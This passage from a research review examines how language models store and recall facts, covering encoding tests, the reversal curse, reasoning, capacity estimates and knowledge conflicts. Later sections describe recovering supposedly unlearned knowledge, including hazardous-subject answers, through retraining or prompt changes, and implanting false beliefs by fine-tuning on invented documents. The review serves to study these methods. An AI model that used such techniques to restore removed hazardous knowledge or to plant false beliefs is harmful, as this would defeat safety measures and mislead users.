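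Part of the gap comes from the scoring rules. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would count as encoding 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but knowing only 0.9⁴ = 66% of them, even though all the questions were equally hard. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect.

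Most of the facts that GPT-5 encoded but did not know without thinking were ones it could recall in one direction. Among the facts it encoded, it answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. It therefore knew about 28% of the facts in one direction only, and failed at least one question in each direction for about 8%.

The wording of the questions seems to have mattered much less than their direction. Calderon and colleagues compared the original wordings with more conversational ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference, whereas wording had large effects on BERT. But these tests compared overall performance, so changing the wording could still have helped with some facts and hurt with others.

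Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed 20% of pages with facts from the least-viewed 20%. For Gemini-3-Pro, popularity made more difference to recall than to encoding. The model encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21.3 points. The researchers infer that models often store rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

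Most of Gemini-3-Pro's errors on rare facts were failures of recall. It failed to encode 5.5% of these facts, and encoded but did not directly recall about 35%. Encoding failures were 11 times as common among rare facts as among popular ones, while recall failures were only 2.4 times as common. The gap between rare and popular facts is smaller for encoding in percentage points, but this doesn't show that popularity affects encoding less than recall, because the encoding scores are so close to 100% that they leave little room for a gap.

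### How much the passage gives away

The encoding test gives the model the strongest cue in the study. A model that had never seen the page could still guess the answer from the passage, which would not count as storage. A correct guess is unlikely for "Bobby Paterson", but a hundred words of context may well be enough to guess a country, a profession or an award.

To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues instructed Gemini to choose answers that required specific knowledge and to reject any that the passage gave away. For example, they told it to reject "Iran" as the completion of a sentence about the Strait of Hormuz, because the passage includes the strait's Persian name. Only 12,031 of 33,709 candidate answers passed these checks. The researchers also turned thinking off for the encoding test to prevent the model from deriving an answer in writing.

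A model may still be able to guess some answers despite these precautions. Gemini had probably learned many of the facts itself, so it was a poor judge of what a model without them could guess. The instructions were also fairly lenient. In one example, "first modern Olympics" is an acceptable completion of a passage about a refurbished stadium in Athens, even though the stadium's location is acknowledged to hint at the Olympics. And even with thinking turned off, a model can combine the passage with its general knowledge in a single forward pass.

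Calderon and colleagues did not run a control with similar passages about facts that the model cannot have learned, such as events after its training. The nearest substitute is the result for Gemma3-1B, a small model that encoded 14.3% of the facts. Guessing can account for at most that 14.3%, but a stronger model might guess better from the same passages.

We can estimate how much guessing would matter. If a model correctly guesses a share g of the facts it has not stored, and the test reports that it encodes a share E, then the share it has actually stored is

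s = (E − g) / (1 − g).

For GPT-5, E is 95.3%. Even if the model could guess half of the facts it had not stored, it would still have stored 90.6% of them all. The same guessing rate would reduce Gemma3-27B's figure from 76.4% to 52.8%. That drop of 23.6 percentage points could account for most of the 31.6% of facts that the test classes as recall failures. The result for the strongest models is therefore much better supported than the claim that mid-sized models store many facts they cannot recall.

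The strongest models also did well without the passage. With or without thinking, GPT-5 passed all four knowledge questions for about 84% of the facts. For the 12% classed as recall failures, the conclusion that GPT-5 stores the fact depends much more on the passage test, although the model may have passed some of the other questions.

### Why reversed questions are harder

In 12 of the 13 models, recall was worse for reverse questions than for direct ones. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) named this problem after testing models on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a small version of GPT-3 on statements that put the description before the name. Given a description, it produced the right name 99.9% of the time, but given a name, it never produced the right description. When the statement was in the prompt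 instead, the same size of model could reverse it at least 96% of the time, so it evidently failed only when it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

Swapping the two names in a question doesn't always produce a fair test. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the original fact has to support the reversed question. For instance, many films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so WikiProfile's reverse question about one of them also gives the director's name.

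On reverse questions, large models do much better with real facts than the small GPT-3 did with invented ones. GPT-5, for example, scored 74%. A likely reason, given in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), is that web text probably states most common facts in both directions.

When Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine models and about as easy for the other four. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary of the study, Calderon and Yona (2026) therefore call the reversal curse a recall problem. They argue that a model that recognises the right answer can't simply be missing the link between the two items.

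However, a link stored in one direction may be enough to recognise the answer to a question asked in either direction. In the toy memory from the first section, W turns the code for France into the code for Paris, but not the reverse. The score aᵀWs uses both codes, so it is the same whichever one appears in the question. A multiple-choice question also supplies both items. A model asked which band Paterson formed could go through the options, recall each band's bassist and pick the band whose bassist is Paterson.

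Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found evidence that models do something like this. They fine-tuned six chat models on text about invented people, which always gave the name first for some people and the description first for others. They then tested the models with open questions, scored by how many words of the right answer appeared in the response, and with four-option multiple-choice questions.

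| Training text | Task | Open questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Give the description | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Give the name | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Give the description | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description first | Give the name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

After name-first training, the models could hardly ever produce the name from the description, but they often recognised it among four options, as Calderon and colleagues would expect. After description-first training, the models usually produced the right name when asked an open question, but did little better than the 25% expected from guessing when choosing it from four options. This second result is harder to explain if recognition is simply an easier form of recall.

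Lin and colleagues suggest that models start recalling from the names in the prompt. If so, a model given name-first training can recall the description that goes with each name and so check each option. A model given description-first training can't do this, and the options distract it from a question it could otherwise answer. To test this explanation, the researchers asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Between 70.5% and 100% of these statements began with a name, depending on the model and the task. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but it wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, and chose him.

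The same strategy could explain the results on WikiProfile. Its reverse questions ask for whichever item came first in the source text, so a model can start from each name in the multiple-choice options and recall the fact in its original order. Some options are also easy to rule out. One of the four options for the Paterson question is the band Friends Again, which is given in the question as the musicians' former band.

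*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what changes when a model learns to reverse facts. Ordinary next-word training left reversal scores near zero. Training that blanked out parts of a statement and made the model fill them in raised scores on invented celebrities to 86.4% for BERT-large and 45.0% for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. When training never blanked out the name that answered the reverse question, both scores fell to zero. The models learned to produce a name from a description only if training had required them to predict such names.

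Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the hidden states from which each model predicted the missing item. The states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and in the Gemma model a simple classifier could not tell such pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. The researchers take this as a sign that the models store the two directions separately. States that predict different words would probably differ anyway, and the researchers note that their classifier could have missed a more complex relationship. Still, both this result and the training experiment suggest that a model has to learn a fact and its reverse separately. A model can therefore store a fact and fail the reverse question, and it can pass a reverse multiple-choice question without having stored the reverse fact.

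### What thinking adds

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. Among models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with about 5–20% of those they did not encode. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored.

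Thinking might also help by making a model's answers more varied, so that more of them are right by luck. This would make the model more likely to be right at least once in several tries, but not more consistent. Models trained to think did become more consistent, which counts against this explanation. The Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, became less consistent.

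A model could also derive the answer from other stored facts. The different recovery rates don't rule this out, because a model that hasn't stored a fact probably hasn't stored the related facts it would need to derive it. Some rates also come from few cases. Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts, and thinking recovered about six of them.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested more directly how thinking helps. They used 2,000 questions, most of them about a single fact, and models whose reasoning could be turned on or off. Their main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and dataset, nearly doubling it in some cases. Questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning did not clearly benefit more than the others, so breaking a problem into steps was probably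 not the main reason for the improvement.

A model runs another forward pass for every token of reasoning. To test whether this extra computation helps by itself, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on the SimpleQA-Verified dataset, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the repeated text reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

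With its own reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller sets of the same questions. So meaningless text produced most of the gain for single answers. But it never matched the model's own reasoning on pass@k, which suggests that the content of the reasoning matters too.

To test the effect of the reasoning's content, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while reasoning. They removed facts that only repeated the question and any that identified the right answer or the model's own answer as the solution. They then turned reasoning off and gave the model the remaining facts. On pass@k, this recovered most of the benefit of reasoning and worked considerably better than meaningless text of the same length. They call this effect *factual priming*.

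For example, without reasoning, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly named Birendra when the researchers gave it the list of earlier kings it had written itself, leaving out the statement that Birendra was the tenth. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

The filter kept facts that mentioned the right answer in some other connection, so the model could have copied the answer from the list. The researchers therefore also tested the list with every fact that mentioned the answer removed. This list helped less, but still considerably more than meaningless text, so copying cannot explain the whole effect.

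A primed answer is not evidence of storage if the list contains or implies it, because the model can then copy or derive it from the prompt. A list of nine kings does not imply the name of the tenth, so the name must come from the weights. But the model may be recalling a different fact, that Birendra succeeded the ninth king, without having stored a link between Birendra and the description "tenth king of Nepal".

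The case for storage is simpler when the added text is meaningless, such as "Let me think.", because it contains no information about the answer. If adding it reliably leads to the right answer, and the answer is hard to guess, the model must have stored the fact or enough other facts to derive it. A single success is less convincing. In one example, the model changed the year an inventor entered a hall of fame from 2019 to 2018, which was correct but could have been luck.

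False statements in a model's reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Harder questions probably lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained between different attempts at the same question. A model that still answers wrongly after reasoning may therefore have stored the fact but failed to give it because of a false statement in its reasoning.

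### Right answers below the top one

All these tests score a model on the answers it gives, but a model also assigns probabilities to answers it doesn't give. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024; accepted at ICLR 2026) uses these probabilities to look for stored facts. In one example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to Olympia, the right answer. The paper's measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the k most probable next tokens.

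Hits@k rises steeply with k. On questions about the most popular subjects in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Llama-3-8B scored 48.3% for k = 5, 83.4% for k = 50 and 90.5% for k = 100. The paper's main text gives 57.9% for k = 5, which does not match its tables. With ordinary answers, the model got only 9.8% of these questions right. Tao and colleagues conclude that the model stores many facts that it fails to express.

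The measure is very lenient. Because tokens are often only pieces of words, Tao and colleagues count a match if any of the top k tokens shares three consecutive characters with the right answer. By that rule, "the" matches "Athens". They report no chance baseline, such as the score for wrong answers of the same kind, so it is impossible to tell how many hits reflect stored facts.

Some of the results look more like chance matches than memory. Qwen2-1.5B answered only 1.2% of the popular DBpedia questions correctly but scored 75.3% on Hits@100, higher than the 70.5% of Llama-2-70B, which has over 40 times as many parameters. Popularity strongly affects recall, but it made little difference to Hits@100. Llama-3-8B scored 90.5% for the most popular subjects and 87.1% for the least popular.

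A second experiment gives better evidence because it requires complete answers. Tao and colleagues suspected that the original prompt, which told models to say "unsure" if they didn't know, hid some answers the models could have given. They removed "unsure", blanks and other uninformative tokens from the candidates, took the most probable remaining token and let the model continue from there. On the popular DBpedia questions, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B, but only from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 16.5% to 16.7% for Mistral-7B. Some of the recovered answers may still be lucky guesses, since the models could no longer decline to answer. Even if none were, Llama-3-8B's 13.6% is far below the 48.3% implied by Hits@5. A later section covers *hidden knowledge*, where a classifier applied to the model's hidden states ranks the right answer higher than the output probabilities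 do.

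## Comparing models trained and not trained on a fact

Lucky guesses are hard to rule out with a single model, because we don't know how often it would answer correctly if it had not learned the fact. We can measure this by testing a second model that never learned it. Because both models receive the same prompt, comparing them is the most direct test of whether the fact is stored in the weights.

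In the ideal design, researchers invent the facts. They write documents in which Anya Forger was born in Princeton, and a second set that is identical except that she was born in Chicago. They train one model on each set, with the same starting weights and the same other text in the same order. Then they ask both models where she was born, in words that neither set of documents uses. A simple measure of storage is

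difference = p_A(Princeton | question) − p_B(Princeton | question),

where A is the model that read about Princeton. If A gives Princeton a probability of 0.60 and B gives it 0.02, the difference is 0.58. If both give it 0.60, something in the name or the question favours Princeton.

Changing the city is better than leaving Forger out of the second set, because a model never trained on her name might give no answer for that reason alone. The new wording matters because a model can memorise a sentence without being able to answer a question about it. Researchers also need many such facts, since random differences in training can change any one answer.

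*SoK*, a survey of memorisation (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), explains why the second model matters. A model may fill in a missing detail of a training record without having memorised it, because it may have learned enough from similar records to predict the detail. If a model trained on the same data without that record can't fill in the detail, memorisation is the better explanation.

Few researchers can afford to train a large model twice, so most either fine-tune an existing model and compare it with the original, or compare one model's answers about facts in its training text with its answers about later events. The second comparison is weaker because the two groups of facts may differ in difficulty. With two closely matched models, researchers can also move some of the weights from one to the other (weight grafting), or try to interpret the weight update without asking the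 model about the fact.

### Memorised biographies that questions could not reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, did not need a second model because they drew their facts at random. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The employer determined the place of work, but the other details were independent. A model that had not read about a person could only guess, and the researchers could calculate how often a guess would be right. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of data to separate recall from reasoning, since no fact in it follows from the others.

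Allen-Zhu and Li wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, picking each sentence from about 50 templates, and trained small models from scratch on these biographies alone. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on the other half. The fine-tuning taught the models how to answer questions without showing them the answers to the test.

With one biography per person, the models memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time when continuing a biography. But they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. They did best on birth dates, at 33%, probably because the date came straight after the name in every biography. Using a larger model and showing it each biography 1,350 times did not solve the problem.

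| Training text for each person | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|
| One biography, details always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies with different wording, same order | 41% |
| Five biographies with different wording and order | 96.6% |
| One biography, with questions about half of the people included from the start | 86.6% |

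Varying the order of the details helped more than varying the wording, and doing both let the model answer questions about nearly all the facts. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's details from the model's hidden states at different points in the biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier could not predict the employer until the token just before its name. At the point before the previous detail, it was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing. When the model had trained on five biographies per person that varied in wording and order, classifiers could predict all six details almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

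The first model seems to have linked the employer to everything before it in the biography, rather than to the person's name. By the definition used so far, its weights store the employer, because the earlier sentences neither contain nor imply it. But the model needs most of the biography as a cue, and a question that gives only the name is not enough. Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap between encoding and recall in large models, but they could not rule out that the passages in their test gave some answers away. The passages here cannot give answers away because the facts are random.

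The last row of the table used the same biographies as the first, but the model was also trained on questions about half of the people while it was still learning the biographies. It could then answer most questions about the others. Including varied biographies of some people also helped the model answer questions about people who had only one each. Whether a model can retrieve a fact when questioned therefore depends partly on what it has learned about other facts.

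The choice of questions for fine-tuning matters too. Ghosal and colleagues found an advantage to fine-tuning on questions about well-known subjects. An advantage of about 10% also appeared in a simulation where models could produce every fact in the format of the original training text, and it shrank when the models had more training before fine-tuning.

### How many bits a weight can hold

Random facts also let researchers count how much a model has stored, because they know exactly how much information the facts contain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, did this with up to 20 million invented people. The possible combinations of pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer give each person

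log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits.

The model must also learn which names exist. If there are a million people and 160 million possible names, this adds log₂(160), or about 7.3 bits each. A model that had learned everything about the million people would have stored about 55 million bits. For a model that has learned less, the estimate is

bits stored ≈ N × (log₂N₀ − L_name + log₂S₀ − L_details),

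where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible combinations of details. The two L terms are the model's average errors in predicting a name and a person's details, measured in bits. A model that guesses the details at random has an error of 47.6 bits and gets no credit for them.

When trained on each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the facts about the million people would take about 27 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

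Models trained on ordinary web text probably store fewer useful facts than this. When one training token in eight came from the biographies and the rest were junk, models that saw each fact 100 times stored about a twentieth as much about the people. Putting a special token before every biography, as a web address might identify a reliable site, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

A model that reaches the 2-bit figure may still be unable to answer questions about the facts it stores. Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed that models trained on varied biographies could answer such questions. But models trained on one fixed biography per person also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, and they could answer questions about almost none of their facts.

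Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, with each token picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They then calculated how many bits it takes to encode a string using the trained model's predictions. If it takes 200 bits, the model has memorised 504 bits of that string. A model not trained on the string gives no saving on average. They added more strings until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising, and took that maximum as the model's capacity.

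Every token of a random string counts towards this total. In the biographies, only the names and details count, although the model also has to learn the sentences around them. The cues also differ, since a model recalls a random string from the string's earlier tokens, and the string has no subject to ask about. The 3.6 bits therefore measure how much arbitrary text the weights can hold, while the 2 bits measure how much of their capacity models used for facts about people. The two figures are compatible, but neither shows which facts a particular model has stored.

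Ordinary text is partly predictable, so Morris and colleagues credit a model only for the bits it saves compared with a reference model that has learned general patterns from much more text. A model that completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" correctly, for example, may have calculated the answer. They also tested whether models could continue a passage from its first 32 tokens. When the training set was large enough and had no duplicates, models reproduced passages they had trained on about as often as passages they had never seen, so general patterns could explain all the successes. In other cases, models could not reproduce any of their training passages, but a test could still identify which passages had been in the training set, with a score of 0.97 out of 1. Reproducing a text is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary evidence that the weights hold information about it.

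### Rare facts in a searchable corpus

For models trained on real text, the closest substitute for a controlled experiment is to search the training text for each fact. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The developers of OLMo 2 have published its entire training corpus.

Ye and colleagues counted how often the names of people, places and other entities appeared in the corpus. They called the most frequent entities the "head" and those that appeared exactly once the "tail". A language model then wrote four-option questions from passages about these entities. For comparison, the researchers collected questions about events after 25 March 2025, the date they took as the models' cutoff. The counts rely on exact matches, so they miss mentions of an entity under another name. They also measure how often an entity is mentioned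 rather than how often the fact is stated.

The 7-billion-parameter model answered 86.5% of questions about head entities correctly and 53.6% of those about tail entities. The largest model scored 92.2% and 68.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so the models did much better than chance even on entities that appeared once.

Ye and colleagues also report that the smallest model internally separates right from wrong answers about tail entities with a score of 84%, and conclude that it stores many rare facts that it fails to express. But this score isn't directly comparable to the 54%, which is the share of questions answered correctly. The 84% comes from a probe trained on hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the average probability of being right that the probe gave to right answers, so a probe that called every answer right would score 100%.

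Another of their tests allows a fairer comparison. A classifier uses the model's hidden states to pick one of the four options, and the test measures its accuracy. The table shows this accuracy for the smallest model, including on events after the cutoff.

| Questions | Model's own answers | Classifier's picks | Average probe score for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head entities | 86.5% | 90.8% | 82.3% |
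| Tail entities | 53.6% | 75.7% | 84.3% |
| Current events after the cutoff | 47.5% | 67.1% | 80.8% |
| RealTime QA, a set of news questions, after the cutoff | 24.6% | 37.6% | 41.6% |

The classifier beat the model by 22 percentage points on tail entities and by almost 20 on current events, which the model should not have been able to learn about. The classifier may have learned what right answers tend to look like, or combined the question with older knowledge. In both cases, a classifier that reads hidden states can beat the model's answers even when the model has not stored the fact. The model scored 53.6% on tail entities, only slightly better than its 47.5% on current events. This comparison is rough because the questions differ in kind, but it gives reason to doubt that the model had stored many of the rare facts.

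Ye and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether their answers were correct. The largest model judged correctly about 84% of the time on academic questions and 80% on web questions from the training corpus. On questions about later events, its accuracy fell to 53–55%, or about 49–50% when it reasoned step by step first, which the researchers describe as a collapse to chance.

The later events in that comparison were a biased sample. Ye and colleagues wanted to remove questions that older knowledge could answer, so they had all three models answer each question 11 times in their own words and dropped the question if any attempt was right. They acknowledge that this favours questions the models fail. Without the filter, the largest model's self-assessment was right 64–67% of the time.

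Self-assessment scores also depend on how often the answers are right. The largest model answered 83% of the academic questions and 80% of the web questions correctly, so it would have scored about as well on self-assessment by calling every answer correct. Doing the same for later events would have scored poorly, because the model was wrong more often than right in the filtered set. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for this imbalance. The drop in self-assessment scores could therefore come partly from a tendency to approve answers, rather than from the model losing an ability to recognise what it knows.

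### Removing a fact and seeing whether it returns

Researchers can also start with a model that has learned a fact and try to make it forget that fact. This is called unlearning, and developers hope to use it to remove private or dangerous information. If the model stops giving the answer after unlearning, its weights may no longer hold the fact, or they may still hold it in a form that ordinary questions no longer elicit.

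Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without mentioning questions. If Y is the right answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, the method has removed the fact when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

which means that the unlearned weights carry no information about the answer. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. After successful unlearning, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which of the two years the model had originally learned.

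Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger test it indirectly. They choose facts that don't help predict one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold answers, but it can't teach the model the test facts. If the model recovers those facts, its weights must still have held them after unlearning.

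They tried this on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods. One trained the model to make the original text less probable, one disrupted its hidden states on the targeted topics, and one trained it on wrong answers. The facts were dates and the answers to exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects, all of which the model had learned in its original training. Whenever unlearning left the model's other abilities largely intact, retraining brought accuracy on the test facts back to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining.

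The 88% recovery rate includes lucky guesses, so it isn't the share of facts that survived. On four-option questions, a model that had lost every fact would still get about 25% right. If the original model scored 70%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, or 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing, so a large majority of the facts would still have returned.

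For invented people with random birth years, Deeb and Roger also ran the required control, retraining a model that had never seen any of the birth years. Its score on the test facts never rose above 31.2%, so little about those facts could be inferred from the retraining data. Deeb and Roger could not run this control for the real facts because they had no version of Llama that had never learned them.

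The invented birth years were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger had to teach them to the model by fine-tuning, and two of the three unlearning methods then kept recovery below 35%. They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. This is a problem for the ideal design described above. Invented facts are the easiest to control, but if researchers add them to a finished model, it may store them differently from facts it learned in its original training.

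To check that retraining can find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned facts fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. They warn, however, that retraining might fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, so a failed recovery doesn't prove that the facts are gone.

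*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects that retraining changes the weights, and so produces a new model instead of testing the unlearned one. The paper's method changes only the prompt, emphasising the words that unlearning trained the model to neglect. This recovered about twice as much supposedly forgotten knowledge as sampling varied answers. The objection is right about what the unlearned model would output, but it is weaker when the question is whether the model stores a fact. If the retraining data contain no information about the fact, the retrained model can only have got it from the unlearned weights.

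The content of the retraining data therefore matters, and questions in the same form as the test can restore more than questions about the unlearned subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, used a model that had learned about 200 invented authors. They made the model unlearn ten of these authors, then tested whether it could name them from descriptions such as a place and date of birth. Retraining on the same kind of question about other authors brought the names back, and with one unlearning method it restored them completely. Retraining on different questions about the unlearned authors brought back far fewer names, even though those questions contained them.

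The other authors' questions could not have taught the model the missing names, so they are good evidence that the weights still held those names. They also suggest that unlearning had mainly suppressed a way of answering. The weaker result for the other questions may reflect the reversal curse, because many of them go from the name to the description while the test goes the other way. When Yoon and colleagues first reworded the unlearning data in many ways, the names were much less likely to return.

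Yoon and colleagues made a language model unlearn facts about Harry Potter, then retrained it on the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum". This restored its answers about as well as retraining on text about Harry Potter did. They measured recovery by how many words the answers shared with the original model's, so some of this recovery could be a return to the model's usual phrasing.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tested whether retraining restores unlearned knowledge simply because any small change disturbs a fragile block on it. The paper compared how a network's weights moved during unlearning and during later training on unrelated data. The later changes consistently ran along the same line as the earlier ones, which random drift would not produce. This suggests that the unrelated training was partly undoing the unlearning.

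Unlearning methods may also differ in what they do to the weights. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how strongly each fact was connected to others. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily, with an average correlation between connectedness and recall of 0.39 to 0.51. After a method that trains the model to give generic answers, the correlation was weaker but still positive. After a method that directly trains the model to make the original text less likely, it was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject. The paper attributes this to the second method damaging weights that many facts share, which harms the best-connected facts most. If so, some facts that stop appearing in a model's answers have been degraded in the weights, while others are only harder to retrieve.

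### False facts in the weights and in the prompt

Training can also add a claim that the original model would reject. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Because the claims were false, the original model was a natural comparison. The researchers could also put the same claims in a prompt to see how the model behaved with its weights unchanged.

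The researchers compared three ways of introducing a claim. First, they put it in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions written by another model. Second, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to replace one fact with another. Third, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles and textbook passages, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

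Besides asking for the baking temperature, Slocum and colleagues had the models write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Both the prompted models and those trained on documents used most of the false claims in such tasks. AlphaEdit often succeeded with one aspect of a claim but didn't produce consistent answers.

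The comparison with the original model was essential for claims about recent events. Many of these claims denied that a surprising event had happened, and the original model often agreed because it had no information about the event. Without this baseline, such agreement would have looked like an effect of training. The original model also refused to answer about half of the direct questions about these events, while the fine-tuned model refused a fifth. The scores cover only the questions each model answered.

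The prompted and document-trained models differed most when someone challenged the claim. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just learned something false and should rely on common sense, asked them to find errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The prompted models often went back to the truth, while the document-trained models mostly kept asserting the claim and sometimes argued for it, except when it contradicted basic knowledge.

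We would expect this if the prompt left the original fact in place. A prompted model can still recall 350°F from its weights, and a challenge gives it a reason to do so. The model may give up the false claim because it is following the latest instruction, rather than because its belief is weak. But the prompt argued for the false answer, so the true one presumably comes from the weights.

More reasoning made little difference to the document-trained claims. In a separate test, the researchers told Qwen3-32B to look for contradictions and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It sometimes recalled that 350°F was the usual advice and still chose 450°F. The training had evidently not erased the true fact, so a model's weights can hold both a fact and a claim that contradicts it.

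A model trained on a false fact can use it in one task and reject it in another, so a single question can give a misleading picture of what the model has stored. One model had learned from documents that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for differences in the models' hidden states. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to tell true claims from false ones, including claims on subjects the probes had not seen. The probes labelled most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but they labelled as true all the false claims about events after the model's cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. A successful probe doesn't necessarily mean that the model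 disbelieves the claim, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, which may have left a trace in the hidden states.

By contrast, ordinary truth probes, trained only on general knowledge, classified most of the false claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false, whether the claim came from training or only from the prompt. These probes therefore did little to distinguish a claim stored in the weights from one the model had just read.

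## Telling recall from weights apart from reading the context

A prompt and a model's weights can supply different answers to the same question. When Slocum and colleagues put a false baking temperature in a prompt, the model used it, but often went back to the true one when challenged. Researchers create such conflicts to find out where an answer came from.

A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. If the model answers "London", it has followed the prompt. If it answers "Warsaw", the answer came from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain or imply it. Any other answer matches neither source.

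If a prompt falsely states that Poland's capital is London and the model still answers "Warsaw", that is good evidence that it has stored the fact, but answering "London" isn't evidence that it hasn't. Suppose, as a simplification, that the weights and the prompt each add to an answer's score. For Poland, the weights add 5 to "Warsaw" and the prompt adds 6 to "London", so the model answers "London". For Bhutan, the weights add only 2 to the correct answer, "Thimphu", but the prompt's false statement is less convincing and adds only 1 to the wrong answer, so the model answers "Thimphu". The model gets only Bhutan right, even though it has stored Poland's capital more strongly. The test shows only which contribution was larger, and rewording the prompt can reverse the result without any change to the weights.

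### What decides the conflict

Longpre and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, started with questions that a model could answer correctly from a passage. They replaced the answer in the passage with another of the same kind, such as one person's name with another's, and asked again. The standard score for such tests is the memorisation ratio,

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

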